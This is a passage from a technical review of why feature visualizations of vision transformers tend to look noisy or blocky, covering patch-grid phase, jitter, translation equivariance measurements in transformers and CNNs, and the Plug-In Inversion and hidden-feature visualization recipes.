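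$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi n/P)}{n\,\sin(\pi/P)}\right|, \qquad n = 2j+1,$$

of its strength. With 16-pixel patches, jitter of ±4 leaves 56 percent of the wave and jitter of ±8 leaves 6 percent. With 32-pixel patches the same ranges leave 88 and 60 percent. One-pixel stripes fare much worse, since ±4 already cuts them to 11 percent. Moderate jitter can therefore clear away the fine grain of the noise and leave structure on the scale of the patches, which would look blocky. In a real network $g_p$ varies from patch to patch and changes with the phase, so these percentages indicate a tendency and not the amount of blockiness to expect.

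*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026), a method for explaining individual predictions, uses the same kind of averaging. The paper attributes grid-like patterns in pixel-level explanations of vision transformers to patch embedding and attention. The method slightly transforms the image, computes the explanation, undoes the transformation and averages the results, which suppresses the grid. It uses a modified gradient that treats the attention weights as fixed, so the result may not hold for the plain gradient used in activation maximization.

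### Pixel changes that no token registers

In ViT-B/32, a patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, but its token has 768 entries, so the matrix $E$ has rank at most 768. At least 2,304 independent directions of change within each patch, three quarters of the total, therefore leave the token unchanged. The gradient $E^{\top} g_p$ has no component along any of these directions.

When optimization starts from random noise, plain gradient ascent on a fixed grid can't change the part of the noise that lies in these directions. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, about three quarters of its energy will remain at the end, however strongly the target responds. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each pixel separately, so they can change the image in these directions, but the objective doesn't guide those changes. Blurring and total variation penalties do affect this noise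 because they act on the pixels directly.

Jitter moves the patch grid relative to the image, so a change that leaves the tokens unchanged at one grid position usually alters them at another. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 pixel values, but each grid position supplies at most 49 × 768 = 37,632 independent directions. At least four positions are therefore needed before every direction can receive a gradient. Jitter of ±1 pixel supplies nine, but these may not be enough, since four is only a lower bound. If the filters respond weakly to very fine patterns at every position, moving the grid does little to reveal them.

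ViT-B/16 doesn't have to lose information this way, because it maps the 768 pixel values in each patch to 768 token entries. ViT-L/16 maps them to 1,024. But in both models, directions to which $E$ responds weakly still get weak gradients.

*Representation in Vision Transformers and Attentionless Models* gives some evidence that the loss in ViT-B/32 is real. The paper tries to reconstruct a photograph from the output of the patch embedding alone. For ViT-B/32, the reconstruction was less clear than one from the first layer of ResNet-50, even after training had improved it. For ViT-L/16, an untrained embedding was enough for an accurate reconstruction. These are comparisons by eye on single images, but they agree with the count of dimensions.

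Null directions, the pixel changes that a transformer ignores, are a separate problem from missing equivariance. A transformer that tolerates shifts perfectly could still ignore most of the pixel changes within a 32-pixel patch. If the patches were 8 pixels wide, there would be no forced null directions, even in a transformer that tolerates shifts poorly.

### Rotation and rescaling

Rotating an image by a small angle moves each pixel by an amount proportional to its distance from the centre. At 5 degrees, the largest rotation in the Lucid recipe, the middle of an edge of a 224-pixel image moves by about 10 pixels, while a point 16 pixels from the centre moves by only 1.4 pixels. Rescaling by 5 percent moves the middle of the edge by 5.6 pixels.

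A small rotation or rescaling distorts each patch only slightly. For example, a 5-degree rotation moves the edge of a 16-pixel patch by about 0.7 pixels relative to the patch's centre. For the patch embedding, the effect is therefore close to a shift whose size varies across the image, whereas jitter shifts all patches equally at each step. Rotation and rescaling barely move the patches near the image's centre, so neither can replace jitter there.

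Any difficulty a transformer has with shifts by part of a patch should therefore also appear under rotation and rescaling. *Harmformer* (2024) points out that self-attention is equivariant to reordering patches, but translation and rotation act on pixels, and in general reordering patches cannot reproduce them.

A quarter turn is a useful exception because it maps a square grid onto itself. It moves every patch to another patch's place and turns its contents. *What DINO saw* applied quarter turns to the same segmentation task, and the score of the version without positional encoding fell from 0.757 to 0.436. That version is unaffected by the order of its patches, so the drop must come from their turned contents. A CNN's score would probably fall a good deal too.

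Rescaling and rotation have one advantage over whole-pixel jitter because they interpolate. Each new pixel mixes neighbouring old ones, so an old pixel near a patch border can contribute to new pixels on both sides. The old pixel's gradient then combines information from two tokens in a single step. With whole-pixel jitter, this takes several steps, as the border moves past the pixel.

### Why the same stride does less harm in a CNN

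A large stride alone doesn't set transformers apart, because the last layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 have a cumulative stride of 32 pixels. By Zhang's analysis, those layers are guaranteed to be exactly shift-equivariant only for shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels. A transformer with 16-pixel patches and no positional embeddings has the same guarantee for every multiple of 16, so in theory its guarantee covers more shifts.

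The important difference is in the shifts between those multiples. A CNN typically halves its resolution several times, and at each stage most of its windows overlap. When a small detail moves by one pixel, some windows that contained it still do, and the response moves gradually from one position to the next. In the patch embedding, a detail that crosses a patch border moves completely from one token to another. However, overlap doesn't guarantee a smooth response, and some CNN layers have no overlap.

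Michaeli and Soudry explain why reducing the resolution in stages helps. A patch embedding could in principle become equivariant by running at stride 1, blurring its output and then discarding most of the positions. But for an overall stride of 16, the blur would have to be strong enough to remove most of the fine detail. A network that downsamples gradually can blur lightly at each stage and encode the detail in its channels before the resolution drops.

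Gruver and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes to a trained network's equivariance error. In vision transformers, the patch embedding contributed the most, and the rest was spread evenly over the normalization, feed-forward and attention layers. In CNNs, much of the error came from downsampling and from the nonlinear functions between layers. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same under rotation and other transformations as under translation, which suggests that coarse sampling is the common cause. The patch embedding is therefore the main layer to examine in a transformer, though removing its error would not make the network perfectly equivariant.

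### What hybrid designs restore

Several designs bring convolutional properties back into transformers, and each repairs a different part of the problem.

Swin, a widely used transformer, restricts attention to local windows of tokens, moves those windows between layers and merges neighbouring tokens as the network gets deeper. This restores locality and a gradual loss of resolution, but it also adds new fixed grids. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that the windows keep the same tokens only if a shift is a multiple of the window size, and that merging is a convolution with non-overlapping windows. Swin therefore remains sensitive to small shifts.

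ConViT initializes some of its attention heads as local filters over neighbouring tokens, and training can loosen this locality. This local bias can make the network treat neighbouring patches more uniformly across the image. But it acts on the tokens after the network has cut the image into patches, so the content of each patch still depends on the phase of the patch grid.

Convolutional stems replace the patch embedding with a short stack of small convolutions. One version uses four layers with 3 by 3 filters. If each layer has stride 2, the total stride is still 16, but every token draws on a square of 31 by 31 pixels that overlaps the next token's square by 15 pixels, so a pixel near a border receives gradients from both sides. The stem still doesn't guarantee equivariance for shifts that fall between multiples of 16 pixels. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT, a transformer with this type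 of stem, under random wrap-around shifts by whole pixels. The smallest model kept its predicted class for 83.7 percent of images, and a larger one for 91.4 percent. After they added careful blurring and replaced the other layers that break equivariance, both figures rose above 99 percent.

Another approach uses the image to choose where the grid sits. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues computed the tokens at every grid offset and kept the offset whose tokens had the highest energy, so a shifted image yields the same tokens in a different order. They extended the idea to attention windows and patch merging, and reached full consistency under wrap-around shifts on four architectures, including Swin. Ding and colleagues used a similar method to raise the consistency of a small vision transformer from 86.6 to 100 percent without losing accuracy.

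Wrap-around jitter would not change the class scores of such a network, because they are the same for every shift. So full equivariance would not make the CNN recipe work.

### The missing-equivariance hypothesis

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Plug-In Inversion* that class inversion uses jitter because different views of the same image should receive similar scores for the target class. Convolution helps ensure this, but a transformer with 16-pixel patches may encode one pattern in 256 different ways, one for each position relative to the patch grid, and nothing in the architecture requires those encodings to be similar. The objective averaged over jittered views will favour the pattern only if the target responds to many of its encodings.

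The strongest form of the hypothesis is that trained transformers only partly learn to recognize a pattern at different offsets from the patch grid. Jitter would then combine conflicting gradients, weakening the activation from the wanted pattern as well as from the noise. The optimizer would settle on features that work across offsets, perhaps coarse colours or repeated textures. Rotation and rescaling would add to the conflict by giving neighbouring patches different offsets. Positional embeddings would reduce the activation further whenever the pattern moved to another token.

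*GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) makes part of this argument for a different task, reconstructing private training images from the gradients that a network produces during training. It states that vision transformers "lack inherent inductive image biases" and reports that reconstructed patches often ended up in the wrong places, because several arrangements fitted the gradients equally well. Adding a penalty on differences between the pixels on either side of each patch border improved the arrangement. This argument concerns the order of patches, whereas jitter mainly changes what is inside them. The architecture suggests that the argument extends to jitter, but this is a hypothesis.

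The architecture suggests other possible causes. If the jitter range is too narrow, patch-scale structure stays in the gradient, and a wider range would remove it without changing the network's equivariance. In ViT-B/32, the null directions also preserve noise from the starting image. Ghiasi and colleagues, in their study of what vision transformers learn, suggest a different cause. They found that keys, queries and values gave uninterpretable images while the wider feed-forward layers of the same model gave clear ones, and they suspect that the narrower layers pack too many concepts into too few dimensions. All these layers sit behind the same patch embedding, so the phase problem alone doesn't explain why some are so much easier to visualize.

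## Are trained vision transformers less translation-equivariant than convolutional networks?

The class scores of a trained vision transformer are about as stable under very small shifts as those of a CNN with the same accuracy. In measurements of single channels in the middle layers, however, the CNN is more translation-equivariant. Both kinds of measurement used photographs rather than images made by activation maximization.

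### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance by shifting an image a tiny distance $t$, running the network, and shifting the output back. In an equivariant network the second shift exactly undoes the effect of the first, so the result doesn't depend on $t$. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it does change:

$$\mathcal{L} f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_{-t}\, f(T_t x).$$

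Class scores have no position, so there is nothing to shift back. The formula then reduces to the rate at which the scores change as the image slides. The local equivariance error averages the squared size of this rate over the images in a dataset and divides by the number of outputs $K$:

$$\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|\mathcal{L} f(x)\|^2.$$

A small rotation or shear can replace the shift. All three transformations need brightness values between pixels, which Gruver and colleagues obtained by bilinear interpolation.

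If the derivative is zero for every image and direction, the network is also equivariant under large shifts, because a large shift is a sequence of tiny ones. A small error doesn't guarantee this, because small changes in the output can add up to a large one over the 16 pixels of a typical jitter.

### What 410 classifiers showed

Gruver and colleagues computed this error for 410 pretrained classifiers: CNNs, transformers and mixers, which replace attention with feed-forward layers that combine patches. More accurate models had lower errors. Among equally accurate models, convolutional and other architectures did not differ significantly in error, and the trends for rotation and shear were similar. Two other measures using shifts of up to 10 pixels gave consistent results, which makes the finding more relevant to jitter than a test of infinitesimal shifts alone.

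The study measured probabilities, whereas class visualizations usually maximize logits. When one logit rises slightly and the others stay fixed, the probability $p$ of that class changes by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a confident classifier can have stable probabilities and unstable logits. If accurate models also tend to be more confident, this effect would explain part of the link between accuracy and equivariance. It matters less for the comparison between architectures, unless one family is more confident at the same accuracy.

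Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) raise a different objection in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, which is that the Lie derivative requires the experimenter to specify how the output should transform, and a wrong choice makes an equivariant network score badly. In their test on point clouds, an exactly rotation-equivariant model got the worst error of four models, about 1.00. An untrained network got the best, 0.25, because its output hardly responded to the input. Neither problem seems serious for Gruver's main comparison, because a classifier's probabilities should stay the same when the image moves a little, and a network with high accuracy must respond to its input.

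### Where the error comes from

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so the error of a network with $N$ layers splits into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_N \circ \cdots \circ f_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i\, \mathcal{L} f_i.$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian of all the layers after layer $i$, which describes how much they amplify or dampen layer $i$'s error. This sum is the basis for the earlier result that the patch embedding is the largest single source of error in transformers, while downsampling and nonlinearities account for much of the error in CNNs.

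The patch embedding can have a large share without the total being large, because the terms are vectors that can partly cancel. At equal accuracy, the totals were about the same in both families. The shares also describe effects on the class probabilities. When the target is a channel in the third block, only the first three blocks can compensate for the patch embedding.

Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the error in both families to aliasing. A grid of samples can represent a wave only if it has at least two samples per cycle, and a faster wave shows up as a slower one. Take a row of 16 pixels with a brightness wave of 6 cycles, and keep every second pixel, as a layer with stride 2 does. The eight remaining samples can represent at most 4 cycles. They are

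$$1,\ 0,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ -1,\ 0,$$

which is a wave of 2 cycles. Now move the original image one pixel to the right. If the slow wave moved with it, the samples would start 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71. In fact they start −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71. The slow wave has moved three pixels to the left, and the next layer receives the exact opposite of the correct signal.

Gruver and colleagues proved that a wave of strength $H$ that changes from $n$ cycles to $m$ adds an amount proportional to $H^2(m-n)^2$ to the squared Lie derivative. In the example, $m$ is −2 because the wave's direction is reversed, so $(m-n)^2$ is 64. Waves slow enough to keep the same number of cycles after sampling add nothing.

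The same arithmetic shows why the patch embedding matters. An image 224 pixels wide can contain waves of up to 112 cycles. In ViT-B/16, each entry of the token vector forms a map only 14 values wide, which can represent waves of up to 7 cycles. Any faster wave that a patch-embedding filter lets through appears in the map as a false slow wave. A first convolution with stride 2 lowers the limit only to 56 cycles. The whole token can still preserve the fine detail, but its entries change in a complicated way when the image shifts, and later layers have to learn to handle that change. The low total errors suggest that they largely do so for photographs.

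Nonlinearities cause aliasing because they put sharp corners, which contain high frequencies, into smooth waves. A nonlinearity that acts on each position separately is exactly equivariant when its feature map shifts by whole positions, so this aliasing breaks equivariance only when the map shifts by a fraction of a position. Whole-pixel jitter still causes fractional shifts, because moving the image by one pixel moves the map by half a position after a stride-2 layer and by a sixteenth of a position after a 16-pixel patch embedding.

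Normalization also adds to the error. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a normalization layer is equivariant to continuous translations only if it computes its standard deviation across positions. The proof covers only CNNs, but Michaeli and Soudry make the same point about transformers, whose layer normalization usually rescales each token separately.

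### What training can do

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur before discarding samples, and Zhang built this into CNNs. In the earlier pooling example, blurring before subsampling changes the output to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, which are much closer than before. With each of three increasingly strong blur filters, ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an image the same label more often, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points.

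Gruver and colleagues found that Zhang's blur also lowered the Lie derivative error of ResNet-50, but that larger models, more data or better training could lower it further. ResNeXt-50, which has almost the same architecture, improved greatly through changes in training alone. One of the successful recipes relied heavily on Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice training images and have no obvious connection to shifts. But Zhang had found that doubling the network's depth, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised consistency by only 0.6 points, so a larger model may not help much when the data and training recipe stay the same.

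The evidence on scale is also less clear-cut for plain vision transformers than it appears, because Gruver and colleagues used the XCiT family for that comparison, and XCiT has a convolutional stem in place of the usual patch embedding.

### Whole-pixel shifts

Jitter moves the image by whole pixels, often with new content entering at one edge. Shifman and Weiss tested this kind of shift on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the vector each network computes for a photograph to retrieve the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class, then checked whether a shifted copy of the photograph retrieved the same image. The table pairs a transformer with a CNN of similar accuracy (all figures are percentages).

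| Model | Accuracy | Same retrieval, 1-pixel shift | Same retrieval, 9-pixel shift | Same label, 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 76.3 | 71.0 | 52.4 | not reported |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 76.7 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 94.5 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 84.1 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 97.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 83.5 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 97.9 |

The CNN is ahead in both pairs, clearly in the first and slightly in the second. The first pair is only roughly matched, because Shifman and Weiss measured the plain transformer's accuracy with a different type of classifier. The gap between the two transformers is larger than the gap within either pair, which agrees with Gruver's conclusion that training and scale matter more than architecture.

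The table also shows that a stable label does not guarantee stability in the rest of the network. ResNet-50 kept the same label for 94.5 percent of one-pixel shifts but retrieved the same image for only 76 percent. Retrieval is a demanding test, since a tiny change can swap two nearly equal candidates, but it is relevant here because a visualization of a hidden layer also depends on more than the final label.

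Michaeli and Soudry found that how models rank on stability can depend on the kind of shift. They used the most damaging shift for each image to compare a plain vision transformer with XCiT, Swin and CvT, which restore some CNN structure. With whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels, the plain transformer lost the most accuracy. With interpolated shifts of at most one pixel, it did better than the standard versions of the other three. The interpolated test resembles the Lie derivative, and the whole-pixel test resembles jitter. Interpolation may make the plain transformer look more stable than it is, because it weakens the fine detail that causes aliasing in the patch embedding. The comparison included no pure CNN, but it suggests that a low Lie derivative error doesn't guarantee stability under jitter.

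### Channels in the middle layers

Visualizations often target a single hidden channel, so equivariance measured inside the network is the most relevant. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) compared four CNNs with a vision transformer and a mixer. They shifted 2,000 photographs diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels and correlated each channel's map with the map a perfectly equivariant channel would have produced. The transformer and the mixer were less equivariant than the CNNs in the early and middle layers.

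A network's output can be stable even when its intermediate channels are not. When Bruintjes and colleagues rotated images by quarter turns, the vision transformer was less equivariant than the CNNs in the intermediate layers, but the most equivariant of the six models after the final pooling. Increasing scale may not make hidden channels more equivariant. In a separate experiment on small images, wider CNNs were less equivariant in their intermediate layers than narrow ones, although their outputs were equally invariant. Random crops during training raised translation equivariance in the middle and late layers.

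Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) reached a similar result by another method in *SEIS*. They rotated images by up to 15 degrees, shifted them by up to 5 percent and rescaled them by up to 10 percent, fairly close to the Lucid recipe. Their equivariance score is 1 when a linear rearrangement of positions turns the original image's activations into those of the transformed image.

| Model | First layers tested | Middle layers | Last layers tested |
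|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 | falling | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The gap in equivariance is very large in the first layers and almost gone in the last. Resolution probably explains some of the early gap, since a CNN's first feature maps are much finer than the transformer's 14 by 14 grid of tokens and can follow a small shift more closely. Removing the positional embeddings lowered the transformer's average equivariance from 0.56 to 0.47, but the network was never trained without them, so the drop doesn't show that positional embeddings create equivariance.

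Schlesinger and colleagues point out that this score misses equivariance when a transformation moves information from one channel to another. This flaw matters less for visualization than for judging a whole network, because a response that has moved to another channel no longer counts towards a single-channel target.

More seriously, both methods ignore the strength of the response, which activation maximization depends on. If a shift halves a channel's activation everywhere, the correlation that Bruintjes and colleagues used is still perfect, and so is the score of Lin and colleagues. For a channel target, the sum of the map has to stay constant, and Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show how subsampling can prevent this. Suppose a detector fires only when an object part lies exactly at the centre of its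 window. With stride 2, it fires only when the part is on an even pixel, so the sum switches on and off as the image moves. A detector with a broader response keeps its sum nearly constant. The studies of middle layers therefore suggest more trouble in transformers, but they don't measure how much activation a channel loses under jitter.

### Images far from the training data

Learned equivariance may not extend to images unlike those in the training data. Azulay and Weiss ranked photographs by their similarity to the training set and shifted each by one pixel. The CNNs' predictions almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but the rate of change approached 30 percent for the least typical. Blurring before subsampling reduced the rate, but it still reached up to 20 percent. By contrast, a small CNN with no subsampling, whose built-in equivariance holds for every image, was perfectly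 invariant even for image sizes absent from its training data.

Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance errors were higher on test images than on training images, and higher again on medical images of tissue and retinas. The increase was comparable for CNNs and transformers, which counts against the idea that transformers lose their equivariance much faster than CNNs on unfamiliar images. The result also fits the fact that an ordinary CNN, because of its large cumulative stride, has to learn how to handle most small shifts too.

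Optimized images are probably further from the training data than any medical photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to distinguish feature visualizations from natural images, which it did with 99.49 percent accuracy. They also found that standard networks process the two kinds of image along largely different paths. A network's tolerance for shifted photographs may therefore be weak evidence of its tolerance for shifted visualizations.

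No published study appears to have measured either architecture's equivariance on images made by activation maximization. The closest evidence is the patch attack on DeiT described earlier, but the square used in that attack resembles the noise that jitter should remove rather than the pattern it should keep.

An experimenter could test the missing-equivariance hypothesis directly, with little compute, by shifting a finished visualization through all 256 patch phases and recording the target's activation at each one. Ercan computes a similar variance across phases, though for tasks that label every pixel of an image. A sharp drop at most phases would support the hypothesis. A steady activation would be harder to interpret if the image was made with jitter, because jitter selects patterns that survive shifts, and the network might tolerate shifts in only a few patterns.

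## What did the first successful transformer visualizations add to jitter?

The first methods to produce recognizable images from vision transformers kept jitter, added random colour changes, and averaged the objective over several altered copies of the image at each step. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues published two such methods in 2022: *Plug-In Inversion* in January, for class scores, and *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* in December, for hidden features. Each method changed several things at once, so the finished images don't show which addition mattered most. The second study also compared layers within one network, which is more informative because the same method worked on some layers and failed on others.

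### A CNN regularizer that transformers could not use

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, had already found a much stronger regularizer for CNNs than jitter. Most CNNs contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel during training and store a running mean $\hat\mu_l$ and variance $\hat\sigma_l^2$ of its activations. These stored numbers summarize how each layer $l$ behaved on the training photographs. The method, DeepInversion, penalizes an image whose activations have different statistics:

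$$R_{\text{feature}}(x) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(x) - \hat\sigma_l^2\|_2.$$

On ResNet-50, the penalty raised the Inception score of the images about tenfold. This score comes from a separate classifier that assigns class probabilities $p(y|x)$ to each generated image:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over all the images, and KL measures how far two distributions differ. The score is 1 at worst. It rises when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

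Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which doesn't store the statistics that DeepInversion's penalty needs, so Ghiasi and colleagues could not apply the penalty to them. *VITAL* (2025), a later paper presenting another visualization method, lists the lack of transformer support among DeepInversion's weaknesses.

Yin and colleagues also estimated the statistics from real images, as a substitute for the stored values in networks without batch normalization. They used the synthesized images to train a second network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. That network reached 83.6 percent accuracy with statistics from 100 real images and 84.4 percent with the stored values. An experimenter who has some photographs can do the same calculation in a transformer. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) instead borrowed batch normalization from CNNs to get clearer images from a CLIP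 transformer with 32-pixel patches.

The missing statistics are one reason, unrelated to shifts, that early transformer images could look worse than the best CNN images. A comparison between DeepInversion on a CNN and jitter on a transformer changes both the architecture and the regularizer.

### How Plug-In Inversion works

Ghiasi and colleagues wanted the same settings to work on any image classifier. Total variation and similar penalties need a weight, and the best weight varies widely between networks. *Plug-In Inversion* therefore uses augmentations (changes to the image) instead of explicit penalties.

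Zoom builds the image from coarse to fine. The program starts at low resolution, optimizes for a fixed number of steps, enlarges the result and continues. Yin and colleagues had used a two-step version, from 112 to 224 pixels, mainly to save time. Ghiasi and colleagues keep zooming throughout the optimization. In their example without zoom, the image edges cut the object apart.

Centering restricts where the object can form. The program first optimizes a small square, then surrounds it with random noise and optimizes the larger area. Ghiasi and colleagues observed that without centering, most of the recognizable content in a CNN's visualizations scattered to the image edges, which they attribute to the network's shift invariance. A network without that invariance should therefore need centering less.

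The full method combines the two. Each stage enlarges the previous image to a size halfway between the old resolution and the new one, then fills the border with noise. If one stage ends at 64 pixels and the next works at 96, the program enlarges the image to 80 pixels and adds 8 pixels of noise on every side.

This procedure also changes how the image lines up with the patch grid. If a transformer with 32-pixel patches has produced block edges at pixels 0, 32 and 64 of the smaller image, those edges move to pixels 8, 48 and 88 of the larger one. None of them falls on the larger image's patch borders, which are at 0, 32, 64 and 96. Zoom and centering may therefore break up patch-grid artifacts in the same way as jitter, although Ghiasi and colleagues proposed them for a different purpose.

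ColorShift rescales and offsets each colour channel at random:

$$\mathrm{CS}(x) = \sigma x + \mu.$$

For hidden features, Ghiasi and colleagues set $\mu$ between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ to $e^u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1, so contrast changes by a factor between 0.37 and 2.72. Red, green and blue each get their own values, which apply to every pixel in that channel.

If the target responded linearly to the pixels, ColorShift would have almost no effect. The average of $\sigma$ is about 1.18 and the average of $\mu$ is zero, so the average gradient would keep its direction and become 18 percent longer. ColorShift matters because real networks are nonlinear. A pattern that excites the target only at particular colour values loses more activation under the random changes than one that depends on shape.

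Applying ColorShift before or after a shift gives the same image, so it can't supply missing translation equivariance. But it can help with another weakness of ViT-B/32, which is that some pixel changes leave its tokens unchanged. At a fixed grid position, the gradient for a patch can point in at most 768 of 3,072 independent directions. ColorShift multiplies the gradient's three colour channels by different random factors, which raises the limit to 3 × 768 = 2,304. Reaching every direction takes at least four grid positions without ColorShift, but two could in principle be enough with it.

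Augmentation ensembling averages the objective over several altered copies of the image at each step. If the copies' gradients differ at random, averaging $e$ of them shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{e}$, or 5.7 for 32 copies. Each copy needs its own random draw. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), which optimizes images against CLIP, switched to a different software library because PyTorch's default augmentations would have changed every copy in the same way.

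Ghiasi and colleagues run seven stages of 400 steps each. At every step, the program applies jitter and ColorShift, averages the classification loss over up to 32 copies of the image, and updates the pixels. The full run makes 2,800 updates, close to the 2,560 of the standard Lucid recipe, but passes up to 89,600 copies through the network.

### What the scores show

Ghiasi and colleagues tested the method by making class images from ViT-B/32 and labeling them with other classifiers. On average, these classifiers assigned the intended class to 77.0 percent of the images, compared with 35.2 percent for images from a baseline called DeepDream.

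This baseline is a class-inversion method with penalties on total variation and on the overall size of the pixel values. It differs from the original DeepDream notebook, which started from photographs and amplified whatever a layer detected. Ghiasi and colleagues define the baseline as DeepInversion without the feature regularizer. In DeepInversion, Yin and colleagues randomly flip the image and jitter it by less than 30 pixels before every pass through the network, so by that definition the baseline also uses jitter. The comparison is therefore between two methods that both use jitter, and it can't show the effect of adding or removing jitter.

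Yin and colleagues had already run the same kind of test on ResNet-50, using four other CNNs to evaluate images from their own DeepDream implementation. The table shows their results beside those for the transformer.

| Network visualized | Method | Images that other classifiers label as intended | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% (mean) | 28.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | DeepDream baseline | 35.2% (mean) | 2.72 |
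| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion | 80.1% to 94.4% | 60.6 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepDream baseline | 6.7% to 28.0% | 6.2 |

The baseline did badly on the CNN too. ResNet-50 itself classified all of its DeepDream images correctly, but the four other networks recognized only 19 percent of them on average. The ViT-B/32 figure of 35.2 percent is higher, but the judging networks and implementations differed, so it doesn't show that the transformer was easier to visualize. The Inception scores suggest the opposite, though they also depend on how many images each group generated. Still, jitter with simple penalties was inadequate on a standard CNN by both measures, so these numbers give little reason to think that it works well on CNNs and breaks down only on transformers.

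The measures are imperfect because a classifier can recognize an image that makes little sense to a person. But they rule out images that fool only the network used to produce them, which is the most common failure of unregularized activation maximization.

Plug-In Inversion's clear advantage over DeepDream on ViT-B/32 doesn't extend to every patch-based design. On ResMLP, which has the same non-overlapping patches but no attention, the comparison gave mixed results. A recipe that only fixed the problem of patch phase should have helped there too.

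### Ablations on the wrong network

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributed. Ghiasi and colleagues show several ablations, but all of them use a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They chose this network as a toy example because networks trained this way are easier to invert than ordinary ones.

One series inverted the class "ATM" with and without ColorShift, at total variation weights from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$ (assuming the weights are given as base-10 logarithms). Without ColorShift, a low weight left noise and a high weight blurred the image. With ColorShift, the result hardly depended on the weight. Another series inverted the class "tugboat" with 1 to 64 copies per step, doubling the number each time. Zoom was tested on only one class, a jay, and centering on only one, a border terrier.

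These comparisons show that the additions help even on a CNN, which already has whatever equivariance convolution provides, so ColorShift, zoom and ensembling are general improvements to activation maximization. They may help more on a transformer, but testing that would require removing each one on both a transformer and an ordinary CNN and comparing how much each removal hurts. None of the ablations removes jitter, so its contribution to the transformer images is unknown.

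Ghiasi and colleagues applied the finished method to dozens of pretrained models without changing the settings, which is good evidence that it works across architectures. They believed nobody had successfully inverted vision transformers or large feed-forward image networks before.

### The recipe for hidden features

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues moved from class scores to the features inside the network. They reused part of the earlier method, dropped zoom and centering, and brought back the total variation penalty.

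| | Plug-In Inversion | Recipe for hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Class score | One vector entry, summed over patches |
| Jitter | Yes | Up to 32 pixels in each direction |
| Zoom and centering | Yes | No |
| ColorShift | Yes | Yes |
| Copies per step | Up to 32 | 8 |
| Added pixel noise | No | Standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Total variation penalty | No | Weight 0.00005 |
| Steps | 7 × 400 | 400 |

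Ghiasi and colleagues jitter each copy, then apply ColorShift, then add random noise to every pixel. They report that this combination produced their best images. They kept jitter for transformers and chose a range wide enough to reach every patch phase, even with 32-pixel patches.

They call the noise step Gaussian smoothing, although it doesn't blur the image. It smooths the objective. For noise with a small standard deviation $s$, averaging over many draws $\epsilon$ gives approximately

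$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big] \approx f(x) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

At a narrow peak of $f$, the second derivatives are strongly negative, so the average is much lower than the peak. An image that excites the target only through exact pixel values therefore loses more than one that excites it broadly. Because the noise fades to zero by the last step, the optimizer can add finer detail towards the end.

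The recipe makes 3,200 random shifts (eight copies over 400 steps), only 25% more than the 2,560 in the Lucid recipe. On a 32-pixel grid, each phase comes up about three times on average instead of two and a half. The improvement more plausibly comes from the other differences from Lucid, mainly ColorShift, the noise and the averaging within each step, or from the choice of layer.

Ghiasi and colleagues applied the recipe to 38 models, including plain vision transformers, Swin, ConViT and several other hybrids. They present the results as galleries and give no score for image quality. Scoring each model would have helped test whether missing equivariance is the main obstacle. The hybrids restore different convolutional properties, so if it is, models that lack these properties should give systematically worse images.

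They checked the images against photographs. For a feature in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16, the optimized image resembled gravel. The validation photograph that excited this feature most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the feature responded on the gravel patches but not on the lizard. This agreement suggests that the optimized image showed something the feature responds to.

Ghiasi and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to equivariance. They took the photographs that most activated each feature, blacked out the patches where the feature was inactive, and then blacked out a growing share of the active ones. In every layer except the last, the total response fell roughly in proportion to the share of active patches removed. Each patch's response in those layers thus seems to depend mostly on nearby content, even though attention could have mixed in information from the whole image.

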